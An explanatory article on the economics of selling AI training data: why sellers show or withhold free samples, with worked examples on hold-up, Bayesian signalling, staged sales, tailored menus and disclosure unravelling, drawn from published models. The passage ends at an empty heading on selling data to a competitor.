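# Why sellers of AI training data reveal or withhold samples

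## What is for sale and why buyers cannot judge it before paying

Training data are the examples a machine-learning model learns from, such as text, images, recordings, labelled records, or tasks with a way to score the answer. AI developers gather much of this material themselves or take it from the public web. They also buy it, and *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) reports that deals had reached hundreds of millions of dollars by 2025. A firm that sells training data has to decide how much of it to show before the buyer pays. A buyer who sees none of the data has only the seller's word for what is in the files, but one who sees all of it may no longer need to pay. Much of the research on this choice concerns free samples, which are data that a seller shows or gives away before a sale.

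Publishers such as News Corp and platforms such as Reddit license their existing archives as AI training data. Companies such as Scale AI, Surge and Mercor hire people to label or write new material. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the trade for the research group Epoch AI, describe newer startups that sell practice environments. Such an environment might be a working copy of a spreadsheet program in which a model attempts tasks and an automatic grader scores its work. Brokers buy data from many sources and resell them, and online marketplaces connect buyers and sellers. The seller is often not the person who made the data. In 17 of the 24 large deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas documented, buyers paid only intermediaries.

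Large AI laboratories are the best-known buyers, but firms with narrower needs also buy training data. *Selling Training Data* (Huang, Zhao and Zhong, 2024) mentions the self-driving company Wayve, which adds driving data from carmakers to what its own fleet collects, and OpenAI, which hired Sama to label text for a classifier that detects harmful content.

### The steps of a sale

Most deals are private, and the parties negotiate them one at a time, so the order varies. A typical sale goes roughly like this:

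1. The seller describes the dataset: what each record contains, how many records there are, where they came from. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Markets*, count these descriptions among the signals that sellers use to shape buyers' expectations.
2. The buyer asks for a sample, or finds one that the seller has already posted.
3. The buyer tests whether the data would help with its own task.
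4. The two sides settle a price. Some sellers first ask who the buyer is and what it wants the data for, as Azcoitia and Laoutaris (2022) found in *A Survey of Data Marketplaces and Their Business Models*, which covers 180 data traders.
5. They sign a licence, which fixes what the buyer may do with the data, for how long, and whether the seller may also license them to others.
6. The seller delivers, as a bulk download or through a software connection. Only now can the buyer check the seller's claims against the whole dataset. The licence may oblige it to destroy its copies later.

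A dataset's quality is hard to test before a sale. The quality that matters for price is how much the dataset improves the buyer's estimate or model. *SecDVA* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the model's score on the buyer's own test set after training on the new data, minus its score before. There are two common ways to run this calculation. The buyer can send its model and test set to the seller, who reports the result, but this exposes the buyer's model and the seller can inflate the result. Or the seller can send the dataset to the buyer, but then the buyer has the data before paying for it.

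### Copying, context and inspection

A second copy of a dataset costs almost nothing to make, and two firms can train on the same records at once without interfering with each other. This helps a seller with many customers, but it also means the first customer could resell the data and become a competitor. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that a reseller can alter a dataset enough to disguise its origin without making it less useful, which makes a breach of licence difficult to prove.

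The value of a dataset also depends on what the buyer already has. Suppose a firm wants to estimate the average delivery time in a city from independent measurements. The variance of its estimate (the expected squared error) is σ²/n, where n is the number of measurements and σ² is how widely single measurements scatter. A seller offers 900 measurements. A buyer with 100 of its own would reduce the variance from σ²/100 to σ²/1,000, an improvement of 0.009σ². A buyer that already has 900 would reduce it from σ²/900 to σ²/1,800, an improvement of about 0.0006σ². The same data would therefore reduce the first buyer's variance by roughly sixteen times as much as the second's.

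A dataset's value to a buyer depends on which errors the buyer's model makes, as well as how many. Huang and colleagues compare two AI providers, each with a classifier that screens a chatbot's responses and is right 70% of the time. Provider A wrongly flags 20 of every 100 safe responses and misses 40 of every 100 harmful ones. Provider B wrongly flags 16 and misses 44. A dataset that corrects all the missed harmful responses and 55% of the false alarms would raise A's accuracy to 95.5% and, by the same arithmetic, B's to 96.4%. A could reach 100% by first resetting its classifier to let everything through, because its only errors would then be missed harmful responses, all of which the dataset corrects. A seller who knows only that both providers are 70% accurate therefore cannot work out what either would pay.

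A buyer cannot assess the quality of data without examining them, but examining them makes copying possible. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this the verification paradox. Unlike someone inspecting a used car, a buyer who opens a data file may well leave with a copy of it. Inspection comes closer to delivery the more records the buyer sees and can keep in a usable form.

### Arrow's information paradox

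The general problem is much older than the AI industry. The economist Kenneth Arrow described it in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), which asked whether markets produce enough research. Arrow's information paradox is that a buyer cannot know what a piece of information is worth until he has it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost".

Arrow wrote that there is no problem if the seller can keep property rights over the *use* of the information, a condition that later retellings often omit. The buyer can then look first and still has to pay before using it. Arrow doubted that the law could ever secure such rights completely, because using information productively tends to reveal it, and because it is hard to say where one item of information ends and a similar one begins.

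He also predicted that buyers who could not judge an item would go by the average past value of that kind of information. *Neither Consent nor Property* (2025) reports similar behavior, based on fieldwork in the market for hospital data. Buyers ask for extracts before they sign, but extracts do not show how well a dataset covers rare cases or whether its record-keeping stays reliable at scale. Buyers therefore rely on the hospital's standing and pay more for data from higher-ranked hospitals.

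*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) connects average pricing to the "lemons" problem that George Akerlof described in 1970. If buyers pay an average price for everything, owners of better-than-average data may refuse to sell, and what stays on the market gets worse.

Training data are easier to show in part than the inventions Arrow had in mind, such as a secret formula. A seller with a million records can show a thousand and keep the rest. This only partly resolves the paradox, because the buyer still has to guess what the other 999,000 are like.

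### What a sample does

A free sample can help the buyer judge quality. In the model in *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* (Ananthakrishnan, Fallah and Jordan, 2026), the buyer infers how precise the remaining measurements will be from how widely the free ones scatter. This inference depends on the sample being typical, and the model assumes that sellers do not hand-pick their best records. Real sellers can do so unless the buyer or a platform draws the sample.

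A sample the buyer keeps also gives them usable data. In the earlier example, the buyer has 100 measurements and the seller has 900. If the seller gives away 100 of them, the buyer's variance falls from σ²/100 to σ²/200. The remaining 800 can then reduce it by only 0.004σ², whereas the full 900 would have reduced it by 0.009σ², so the seller has given away a ninth of the data but more than half of its value. Economists call the resulting loss of bargaining power hold-up. The seller loses less if the sample helps the buyer judge the data but has no use of its own, which may be one reason why Azcoitia and Laoutaris found providers posting outdated samples.

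A seller can also learn from a sample how much the data are worth to a particular buyer. Sellers often do not know this, as *Neither Consent nor Property* also reports. A buyer who tests a sample and returns the next morning with detailed questions has revealed interest in the data, and the seller may raise the price. Buyers therefore have a reason to keep their test results private.

Under evaluation-only access, a buyer may inspect or test a sample but may not train on it or keep it. If the restriction works, the buyer learns about the data's quality without receiving any usable data. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues include this kind of access in their model, and they point to licences and controlled computer environments that impose the same restriction in practice. Azcoitia and Laoutaris describe one such environment, the sandbox, where a buyer can work with the real data but cannot download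 them.

A contract or a sandbox still relies on somebody's good behaviour, so some researchers want software to do the enforcing. A program can forget a document it has read, whereas a human expert cannot "unknow" it, as *Conditional Recall* (2025) puts it. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) describes AI agents that read information on a buyer's behalf and then forget whatever the buyer declines to purchase.

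Wang and colleagues use a cryptographic protocol that splits each private number into two random-looking pieces, neither of which reveals anything alone. The buyer's and seller's computers run an approximate version of the training test on the pieces and reveal only the final score. The protocol also ties the seller to the dataset it entered, so the seller cannot test good records and deliver poor ones. The method works, but it is too slow and involved for casual browsing. Testing a single batch of data on a large model takes about two hours, and the parties need a third party to set up the calculation without colluding with either of them. If the seller sees the score, it still learns what the data are worth to the buyer.

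### Beliefs, equilibria and rents

One example covers the few concepts that the economic models share. Suppose a good dataset is worth $100,000 to a buyer and a bad one $20,000. Half of all datasets are good, each seller knows which kind it has, and competing buyers bid the price up to the value they expect. Without evidence of quality, that is $60,000. Akerlof's problem arises if a seller of good data could earn $70,000 by using the data in its own products, because it will then refuse to sell for $60,000.

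Now the seller provides a sample, and the buyer runs a test that 90% of good datasets pass and 30% of bad ones. The buyer's *posterior belief* is what it believes about quality after seeing the evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the chance that a dataset which passed is good:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

The buyer will now pay up to $80,000, so the seller with the $70,000 alternative returns to the market. If the test fails, the chance that the data are good drops to 12.5% and the price falls to $30,000. The sample has made the seller's income riskier, and it has lowered the average income of a seller with bad data.

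Buyers can also learn from what sellers choose to do. Suppose sellers can publish a datasheet, which describes how they made the dataset and what it contains, and auditors check the claims. Publishing costs a seller of good data $10,000 and a seller of bad data $90,000, mostly in expected penalties for lying. Buyers pay $100,000 for data with a datasheet and $20,000 for data without one. The good seller publishes and nets $90,000. The bad seller would net only $10,000 by publishing, so it sells without a datasheet for $20,000. These choices form an *equilibrium*, meaning that no party gains by changing its own choice alone. It is a *separating equilibrium* because sellers of good and bad data act differently, which lets buyers tell them apart.

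Without auditors, a datasheet costs every seller $10,000. Sellers of bad data then publish datasheets too, so buyers can't use them to judge quality, and the price returns to $60,000. If buyers assume that a seller without a datasheet has something to hide, both kinds of seller keep paying for one, because the $50,000 left after costs is still more than the $20,000 they would get without it. This is a *pooling equilibrium*, in which good and bad cases behave alike, or receive the same treatment, and nobody learns anything from behaviour. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* likewise concludes that real datasheets are evidence of quality only if they cost more for sellers of poor data.

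In the pooling case, the seller of bad data makes $30,000 more than it would if buyers knew the data was bad. This is an *information rent*, the extra profit a party earns because it knows something the other does not. Buyers can earn one too. If a seller doesn't know how good its dataset is and asks $60,000 for it, a lone buyer who knows it is good gains $40,000.

### Who knows the quality

Everything in the example followed from the assumption that sellers know what they have. Economists who study samples disagree about whether sellers do, which explains a good part of the difference between their results.

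One approach assumes that neither side knows more than the other. In *Providing Data Samples for Free* (Drakopoulos and Makhdoumi, 2023), the data concern a state of the world that buyer and seller are equally ignorant of. Because the seller has no private knowledge of quality, its refusal to show a sample doesn't imply that the data are poor, and what matters is how much useful information the buyer receives. In a related model by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, sellers commit to a sample size before a customer arrives, and learn how good their data are for that customer only on arrival.

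The more traditional assumption is that the seller knows how valuable the data is and the buyer does not. *Data Evaluation*, published in *Management Science*, models a seller of low-value data that has an incentive to pass itself off as a seller of high-value data. This assumption seems right for at least some of what AI developers buy. Sean Cai, in a conference talk published as AI Engineer's *State of Data* (2026), alleges that suppliers routinely take examples that experts made up to order and sell them as records of real work. A supplier knows which it is selling, but the buyer may have no easy way to find out. Cai is one insider and offers no figures for how common this is.

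In *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy*, He, Yang and Zhao (2026) assume that the buyer, rather than the seller, knows more about what the data is worth. An AI developer can train a series of models on a dataset, measure how performance improves with scale, and work out what the data would contribute to a full-sized model. The owner of a text archive usually has neither the computers nor the staff to do this, so it has only a rough idea of what its archive is worth for training. The buyer therefore earns the information rent, and has a strong incentive to offer the same price for good and bad data so that its offers do not reveal what it knows. In their main model, He, Yang and Zhao assume that the buyer's experiments reveal quality perfectly and at no cost. That is hard to reconcile with Cai's report that AI laboratories spread their orders over 20 to 30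 vendors because they do not trust any one vendor to maintain quality as volume grows.

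## Models of one seller choosing between free samples, staged sales and a single sale

The simplest models of a data sale have one seller and one buyer, who both understand what the data can do for the buyer. The seller can sell everything for a single price, sell the data in stages, or give some away and charge for the rest. Samples can also prove quality, but Ananthakrishnan and colleagues treat that as a separate question, and most of these models leave it out. A free sample therefore has to pay for itself in some other way, which hold-up makes difficult.

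### Hold-up in numbers

Suppose a buyer is estimating an average from 10 records of its own. The variance of its estimate is 100/n, where n is the number of records it holds, so the variance starts at 10. The seller has 100 more records, and adding them all would cut the variance by 9.09, to 0.91. If the buyer will pay $1,000 for each unit of variance removed, the dataset can sell for up to $9,090.

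Now the seller gives away 10 records as a sample. The buyer's variance drops to 5, and the other 90 records can reduce it by only another 4.09. The free tenth of the data provides 55% of the total value, so the seller can charge at most $4,090 for the rest.

| Records given away | Buyer's variance afterwards | What the rest can still remove | Share of the value gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 9.09 | 0% |
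| 1 | 9.09 | 8.18 | 10% |
| 5 | 6.67 | 5.76 | 37% |
| 10 | 5.00 | 4.09 | 55% |
| 50 | 1.67 | 0.76 | 92% |

Free samples use up the most value when the buyer has little data of its own. For a buyer that already holds 1,000 records, ten free ones use up about 11% of the dataset's value, which is roughly their share of the data. But at the same $1,000 a unit, that buyer would pay only about $9 for the whole dataset.

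The seller doesn't have to give the first ten records away. It could charge $5,000 for them and $4,090 for the other 90, for the same total of $9,090. Splitting a sale into stages doesn't reduce the seller's revenue as long as the buyer pays for each stage, though in this example it doesn't increase it either. A free first stage makes sense only if it raises the price of the other 90 records by more than $5,000.

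### Samples that change a decision

Drakopoulos and Makhdoumi found that when the buyer wants a precise estimate, the usual worry about hold-up is justified and the seller does best with a single sale.

This is probably because the variance formula depends on the number of records and not on their contents. The other 90 records will remove 4.09 units of variance whether the ten free ones are surprising or dull, so no sample can make the buyer more eager to buy the rest.

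When a buyer needs the data for a decision, a free sample can raise what the buyer will pay for the rest. Drakopoulos and Makhdoumi give the example of a firm that has to set a price without knowing the market's elasticity, which is how sharply sales fall when the price goes up. A firm that is sure its customers barely respond to price expects market data to confirm the price it already has in mind, so it won't pay much for the data. A few free records in which sales collapse after a small price rise would make it unsure what to charge, and the rest of the data might then be worth more to it than the whole dataset was before.

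The records could also confirm the firm's first guess, which would make the rest worth even less. If the buyer's beliefs are accurate, these changes in value don't favour the seller, because the value of the remaining data falls on average by exactly what the sample was worth to the buyer, as it did with the ten records. Drakopoulos and Makhdoumi's result therefore also requires the buyer's starting estimate to be misspecified, meaning wrong in a way that the buyer does not allow for. Surprises then occur more often than the buyer expects. When the buyer is making a decision and starts from such an estimate, a strategy that opens with free samples can earn strictly more than any single sale.

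They also worked out the best way to charge over time for a seller who releases records at a constant rate. The seller charges a flow price (an amount per day), then at some point releases all the remaining records for a lump sum. If the flow price were zero, the first stage would be a free trial. This scheme is the best only among those with a constant release rate, so a seller who could vary the rate might do better.

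### Selling to a buyer who disagrees

*Information Selling under Prior Disagreement* (Rivera Mora and Rodriguez, 2025) gives an example in which a manager must decide whether to update a firewall. Updating is right if the firm's data are vulnerable and wrong if they are safe, and a right decision is worth 1. The manager is 90% sure which is true. The seller, who can test the system, thinks the two are equally likely. Each knows what the other believes, and neither changes their mind because of it.

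The manager believes he has a nine in ten chance of deciding correctly without help. A complete test is therefore worth only 1/10 to him, and that is the most the seller can get from a single sale.

The seller can instead start with a free, partial test. If the manager's hunch is wrong, this test always gives a doubtful result. If the hunch is right, the test gives a doubtful result one time in nine and otherwise proves it. The seller then offers the complete test at a price of 1/2.

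A manager whose hunch has just passed has no use for another test, so he declines. After a doubtful result, Bayes' rule cuts his confidence from 90% to

(0.9 × 1/9) / (0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 1) = 1/2

The buyer is now guessing, with a one-half chance of deciding correctly. A complete test would make him certain to decide correctly, so he pays the 1/2 for it.

| What is true | Chance of a doubtful result | Seller's average income |
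|---|---|---|
| The manager's hunch is right | 1/9 | 1/18 |
| The manager's hunch is wrong | 1 | 1/2 |

The manager and the seller agree on every figure in this table but disagree about how likely each row is. The seller thinks the rows are equally likely and expects to earn 5/18, nearly three times what a single sale brings in. The manager gives the top row a 90% chance, so he expects to pay 0.9 × 1/18 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 1/10, the same as the complete test would have cost him at the start. If they agreed on the odds, whatever those were, the free test would earn the seller nothing extra.

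Hold-up does no harm here because the free test has no value on its own. After a pass the manager keeps his original choice, and after a doubtful result he is indifferent between that choice and the alternative. He would therefore pay nothing for the test, and Rivera Mora and Rodriguez show that charging for it would reduce the seller's revenue. The ten free records, by contrast, were useful on their own because they let the buyer complete more than half of the work.

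Another of their examples is closer to the situation of data buyers, who often doubt that the data matter for their problem at all. A buyer must choose between two actions that look equally good. The buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that the choice makes no difference, but the seller thinks the chance is only 20%. If the choice does matter, the right action gains 1 and the wrong one loses 1, so full information is worth 1/2 to the buyer. The seller can give away a sample that shows only whether the choice matters and, if it does, charge 1 to reveal the right action. The seller expects to earn 4/5 this way.

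More generally, if buyer and seller disagree at all about the odds, the seller expects to earn more from a two-stage sale than from a single one. This holds for any decision in which no action is always at least as good as the alternatives. The ceiling on the gain is the single-sale price multiplied by the largest ratio between the seller's and the buyer's probability for any one state of the world. In the firewall case, the seller assigns a 50% probability to a state to which the manager assigns 10%, so the ratio is 5 and the ceiling is 1/2. Adding more stages brings the seller closer to that ceiling but never all the way to it.

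A staged sale can also charge for the first test. Suppose the manager is undecided and the seller is 90% sure. The manager would pay 1/2 for a complete test straight away, the most he could ever be willing to pay. Even so, Rivera Mora and Rodriguez's formula gives a two-stage sale worth about 0.57 to the seller, with each test priced at about 0.29. The first test either proves the seller wrong or leaves the manager about 71% convinced that the seller is right. The manager thinks there is a 71% chance that he will want the second test, while the seller thinks the chance is 94%.

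This also fits what Drakopoulos and Makhdoumi found for buyers who want precision. In the variance example, the rest of the data are worth the same whatever the sample shows, so the seller can't profit from a disagreement about what it will show.

Part of this expected profit comes from betting on the seller's beliefs against the manager's. Rivera Mora and Rodriguez note that if the seller could write contracts with unlimited payments in either direction, depending on which state turned out to be true, it would expect to make unlimited money from the disagreement. The 5/18 also depends on the seller's odds, which may be wrong. If the manager's odds are accurate, the free test brings in 1/10 on average, the same as a single sale, though any particular sale brings in either 1/2 or nothing. The free test does worse on average than a single sale only if the manager's hunch is even more likely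 to be right than he thinks.

The assumption I would expect practitioners to balk at is the stubbornness.

The manager knows that someone who tests firewalls for a living thinks the odds are even, but he stays at 90%. A buyer who respected the seller's expertise would move towards the seller's estimate. A single sale would then fetch a higher price, and the seller would have less disagreement to exploit.

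### The case for banning free samples

Rivera Mora and Rodriguez argue that a regulator might want to forbid the free test. Their regulator cares more about the buyer's money than the seller's, and its beliefs lie between the buyer's and the seller's. A regulator exactly halfway between them thinks the manager's hunch is 70% likely to be right. It expects him to pay 0.7 × 1/18 + 0.3 × 1/2, or about 0.19, if the seller may open with the free test. If the test is banned, he pays 0.10. He learns the truth in both cases, so the regulator expects the free test only to make him pay more.

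The same reasoning supports a ban on partial tests, or on any staged sale. Rivera Mora and Rodriguez also apply it to online videos, where viewers give attention instead of money. Advertisements in the middle of an advice video are a staged sale, and requiring them all to run at the start would leave viewers better off.

The argument depends on the buyer already knowing what the product does. The manager understands exactly how reliable each test is, so he can accept or refuse the complete test without trying anything first. Someone buying a million records from an unfamiliar broker usually can't do that, and a ban on samples would leave them relying on the broker's claims. The gain to buyers also disappears if their beliefs were already accurate.

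### Selling proof in pieces

A seller who knows more than the buyer has another reason to sell in stages. *Selling Information* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) studies an agent who wants a firm to hire her for a project, but the firm does not know whether she is competent. She faces Arrow's paradox, because she can prove her competence only by disclosing what she knows, and no property right protects that knowledge. In the paper's solution, she gives away part of the evidence and then sells the rest a little at a time.

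In an invented example, the firm gains 1 by hiring a competent agent and loses 1 by hiring an incompetent one. It initially thinks the agent is 25% likely to be competent, so it would not hire her without evidence. Competent agents pass every test, incompetent agents pass some, and the firm pays before each test.

| What the agent does | Income if competent | Average income if incompetent |
|---|---|---|
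| Sells one complete test for 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gives a free test that a third of incompetent agents pass, then sells a complete test for 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Gives the same free test, sells a test that half of incompetent agents pass for 1/4, then sells a complete test for 1/3 | 0.58 | 0.14 |

The free test raises the firm's belief that the agent is competent from 25% to 50%. At 50% the firm would only break even by hiring her, so the free test has no value to the firm by itself, but it doubles the value of a complete test. The firewall example works the same way. Selling the rest of the test in two pieces then helps a competent agent further, because only a competent agent is sure to reach the last payment.

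If she cut the evidence into ever smaller pieces, her income in this example would approach 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), which is less than the 1 that the firm gains from learning that she is competent. Hörner and Skrzypacz likewise find that the agent can capture only part of the information's value on her own but can extract the maximum with a third party's help.

The average income in every row of the table is 0.25 when weighted by the firm's 25% and 75%. Selling slowly moves money from incompetent agents to competent ones, so an agent who did not yet know which she was would be indifferent to the pace. Rivera Mora and Rodriguez describe Hörner and Skrzypacz's seller this way, and add that in some equilibria she sells everything in the first round. In their own model, nobody has private information, and disagreement alone makes the seller strictly prefer to sell in stages.

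A seller who is confident in its dataset is in a similar position to the competent agent. It should be happy to let the buyer test the data in several rounds, while the owner of a weak dataset should prefer one quick sale. The comparison fails if the evidence is itself useful, because a buyer can train on sample records unless something stops it, whereas a test of competence does none of the project's work.

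### Selling a reduced dataset

A seller can also charge a low price for a reduced version of the data and a high price for the full one. In *Markets for Information*, Bergemann and Bonatti (2018) present an argument for this that they developed with Alex Smolin. Their example is a lender deciding whether to make a loan. Lenders hold different private beliefs about the borrower, so they value the same information differently, and the seller doesn't know what a given lender believes.

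Suppose there are two equally common kinds of lender, and a right decision is worth 1 to each. An optimistic lender thinks the borrower is 70% likely to repay and would lend without more information. A cautious lender thinks repayment is only 20% likely and would refuse. A complete report on the borrower is therefore worth 0.3 to the optimistic lender and 0.2 to the cautious one. If the seller can set only one price, the best choice is 0.2, which both will pay.

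Now the seller adds a partial report that identifies 80% of good borrowers and gives no information about anyone else. The cautious lender will pay up to 0.16 for it because it identifies most of the good borrowers that lender would have turned away. The optimist also values it at 0.16, and so gains nothing by switching to it from the complete report at 0.3. The seller now earns 0.3 from the optimist and 0.16 from the cautious lender, an average of 0.23.

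This works because the partial report leaves out something that one lender needs more than the other. Bergemann and Bonatti report that a seller degrading information should withhold part of it rather than add unbiased noise, which is never the best method. They cite the credit bureau Equifax, which sells a debt-monitoring service in three versions that differ in how many warning signs the lender sees. With two possible states and two possible actions, the best menu never needs more than two versions, however many kinds of buyer there are.

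Selling in stages can also help the seller sort buyers. Rivera Mora and Rodriguez mention an example by Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin with three kinds of buyer, in which the opening test helps the seller find out which kind it is dealing with.

### Why buyers of training data can undo a tailored menu

Huang and colleagues argue that training data differ from a credit report, which concerns one applicant about whom the lender has already formed a view. A dataset of past loans improves a scoring model that the lender will use on future applicants, and the lender can still change how that model behaves, a change the researchers call retuning.

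Their example adds a third AI provider, C, to the A and B described earlier, whose safety classifiers are equally accurate but make different mixes of errors. The seller doesn't know which provider it is dealing with, only how common each kind is. If providers could not retune, it would offer three versions, with prices in units of accuracy (0.10 is worth ten percentage points):

| Intended buyer | Share of buyers | False alarms corrected | Missed harmful responses corrected | Price |
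|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5% | 20% | 40% | 0.10 |
| B | 37.5% | 55% | 100% | 0.26 |
| C | 60% | 100% | 100% | 0.35 |

This menu earns an average of 0.31 per buyer. If A keeps its classifier as it is, it has no reason to buy B's version. With that version, A would reach 95.5% accuracy, which leaves 0.695 after the price, while A's own version leaves 0.700.

But B's version catches every harmful response, so A can reach 100% accuracy by first setting its classifier to let everything through, as described earlier. That leaves A with 0.74 after paying. C can do the same, so it has no reason to pay 0.35 when B's version is in effect the full dataset at a lower price. Given this, the seller does best by selling the full dataset to everyone for 0.30.

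The drop from 0.31 to 0.30 is small, and even the 0.31 depends on an assumption that favors the seller, which is that buyers combine the new data with their own as the seller recommends. If they instead make the best use of the version they reported needing, the maximum falls to 0.30 even if no one combines a false report with retuning.

Huang and colleagues prove that a single price for the full dataset is the best of all possible menus under a condition on how buyers differ. Describe each buyer by two numbers: α, the share of all cases in which its model raises a false alarm, and β, the share in which it misses something harmful. Let f(α, β) be the density of buyers with those error rates. The condition is that, for every pair,

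3f + α(∂f/∂α) + β(∂f/∂β) ≥ 0

Among buyers with the same mix of errors, the condition allows those with more total errors to be rarer, up to a limit. If total errors double, the density of buyers can fall to no less than an eighth of its previous value.

An even spread of buyers easily meets this condition. The full dataset removes every error, so it is worth α + β to a buyer. The seller picks the price that maximises revenue, which is the price times the share of buyers whose α + β is at least that price. When safe and harmful cases are equally common, α + β can be at most 1/2. If buyers are then spread evenly over all possible pairs of α and β, the best price is about 0.29, and two-thirds of them buy.

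The proof relies on a buyer's ability to make its own model worse. A buyer can scramble some of its predictions to imitate any buyer with a less informative model, then use the version the seller designed for that buyer. The seller therefore has to leave each buyer at least as well off as the buyers it could imitate. Buyers whose models are useless can all imitate one another by switching between flagging everything and flagging nothing, so the seller cannot treat them differently. Under the condition on f, these limits prevent the seller from earning any extra profit by tailoring versions.

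The same result holds for some classifiers with more than two categories. For example, image-recognition developers might each have a mixture of clean labels and labels from annotators who were guessing. The developers can differ in how many bad labels they have and which ones, as long as they all have the same clean part.

Two of the assumptions are strong: the seller can produce a dataset that corrects every error, and it can make any reduced version at no cost. Few real datasets come close to correcting every error. The buyers also all want to predict the same thing. *Selling Data* (2019) instead models a seller of consumer data who doesn't know which consumer characteristic the buyer wants to forecast, and who may need to offer a continuum of different statistics. One price looks best when buyers do the same job with models of different quality, but a range of products looks better when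 they do different jobs.

Buyers can also avoid a menu's higher prices by combining cheaper products. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitrage-free Data Pricing*, give the example of a table of advertising targets that costs $3,000 in full, or $1,000 for the men and $1,000 for the women, so a buyer can get the whole table for $2,000. In a less obvious case, a seller adds random noise to a sales forecast and charges 500 for a version with a noise variance of 1 and 200 for a version with a variance of 2. A buyer who averages two independent copies of the noisier version gets a variance of 1 for 400. Wu and colleagues also prove that finding even a nearly optimal menu that prevents such combinations is computationally intractable in general.

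A free sample of usable records is a reduced dataset priced at zero. Under Huang and colleagues' condition, adding one to the menu cannot raise the seller's revenue. A buyer can also open several accounts and combine their samples, which is the kind of combination Wu and colleagues describe. If each account receives a fresh random sample of 1,000 records, a buyer with ten accounts can get up to 10,000 records free. A seller can prevent this by giving everyone the same 1,000 records.

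## Models of a seller who knows the quality of the data

A seller who knows its data are good may show them so that the buyer knows too, a motive missing from most of the models so far. A seller with bad data wants to keep the buyer from finding out. A buyer who understands both motives can learn something about the data from what a seller shows and what it withholds.

### Unravelling

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, working separately, showed that under ideal conditions sellers can't gain by withholding information about quality. Suppose a dataset is equally likely to be worth 2, 4 or 6, and competing buyers pay whatever they expect it to be worth. Each seller knows the value of its own dataset and can prove it at no cost. If no seller offers proof, every dataset sells for the average, which is 4. A seller whose dataset is worth 6 can therefore get more by proving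 it. Buyers then know that any dataset without proof is worth 2 or 4, so they offer 3, and sellers whose datasets are worth 4 prove their value too. Buyers then pay only 2 for a dataset without proof. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for data, a rule forcing sellers to disclose quality would be pointless, because they would all do so anyway.

The argument assumes that proof is free. Robert Verrecchia dropped that assumption in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). If proof costs 1.5, the seller whose data is worth 6 still nets 4.5 and proves its quality. The seller whose data is worth 4 would net only 2.5, so it prefers to stay silent and sell for 3 alongside the seller whose data is worth 2, and unravelling stops after one step.

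Ronald Dye pointed out in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that some sellers may also have no proof to offer. Suppose this is true of half the owners of each kind of dataset. Out of every six sellers, four stay silent. Two own datasets worth 2, and the other two own datasets worth 4 and 6 but can't prove it. Buyers therefore pay (2 + 2 + 4 + 6)/4 = 3.5 for unproven data, and an owner who has proof that its dataset is worth 2 gains 1.5 by hiding it. Lack of proof is probably common among sellers of training data, since few archive owners can run the tests that an AI developer can.

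With data, proving quality may mean giving away some of what is for sale. If a buyer must see enough of a dataset to get half its value before being convinced, the seller whose dataset is worth 6 would have only 3 left to sell. That seller would rather stay silent and take 4, and so would every other seller. In Verrecchia's model the cost of disclosure was the same for every seller, but here the best seller loses the most by proving its quality.

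A seller could announce its own test results instead, but *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets* (2025) classes these as cheap talk, meaning claims that the buyer can't check. Giving away some data may itself persuade the buyer, because only a seller with good data left to sell could make up the loss.

### Revealing part of an idea

*The Sale of Ideas* (Anton and Yao, 2002) shows how this could help an inventor whose idea has no legal protection. Two firms are trying to develop the same product. Suppose each has a 20% chance of succeeding alone, and a firm earns $10 million if it succeeds and its rival fails. If both succeed, competition wipes out their profits.

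The inventor has know-how that would raise a firm's chance to 60%, but the firms can't tell whether she has anything to offer. A contract can't set a price for the idea itself, because no court could establish whether a firm got it from her or thought of it independently.

The seller first tells both firms enough to raise their chances to 40%. They then bid for the rest of the information, which she will give to only one of them. The winner can expect 0.6 × (1 − 0.4) × $10 million = $3.6 million, and the loser 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) × $10 million = $1.6 million. Each firm will therefore bid up to the difference, $2 million. This equals the $10 million prize multiplied by the 20 percentage points she held back, so she earns nothing directly from what she disclosed.

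The form of the payment gives the firms a reason to believe that she still has something to tell. Suppose she has $1 million to put at risk. The winning firm pays her $7.33 million if it is the only one to succeed, and otherwise she pays the firm $1 million. With know-how worth 60%, her expected payment is 0.36 × $7.33 million − 0.64 × $1 million = $2 million.

An inventor whose know-how is worth only 40% could tell the firms all of it and pretend to have more. Under the same contract she would expect 0.24 × $7.33 million − 0.76 × $1 million, or $1 million. She could earn just as much honestly by disclosing up to 30% and selling the rest. An inventor with no useful know-how can't make the disclosure. The firms can therefore infer from the size of the disclosure how much know-how the inventor has left to sell.

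In general, an inventor whose full know-how gives a firm a chance θ of success discloses enough to give both firms a chance

r = L/Π + (1 − L/(αΠ)) × θ

where α is a firm's chance on its own, Π is the prize and L is the money she can put at risk. This holds as long as L is less than αΠ, which is $2 million here. Her expected income is L(θ − α)/α.

Her income depends heavily on her stake. If she can risk only $500,000, she has to disclose up to 50% and her income falls to $1 million. If she can risk $2 million, she could withhold nearly everything and earn the full $4 million that her know-how adds. Anton and Yao point out that an inventor who spends all her savings on development will have little left to stake when she sells, so she may do better to sell earlier or find a financial backer first.

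Her income does not depend on the size of the prize. If the prize doubled to $20 million, inventors would be more tempted to exaggerate, so she would have to disclose up to 50% to be believed, but she would still earn $2 million.

Inventors often waive confidentiality agreements that could have protected them. In *Attracting skeptical buyers* (2008), Anton and Yao explain that inventors do this because doubtful buyers would otherwise not negotiate at all.

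Data sellers have one advantage over this inventor, which is that a court can check whether files changed hands. Their disadvantage is that the owner of a worthless dataset can give away as many records as the owner of a good one, while an inventor can't disclose know-how she doesn't have.

### Selling data to a competitor

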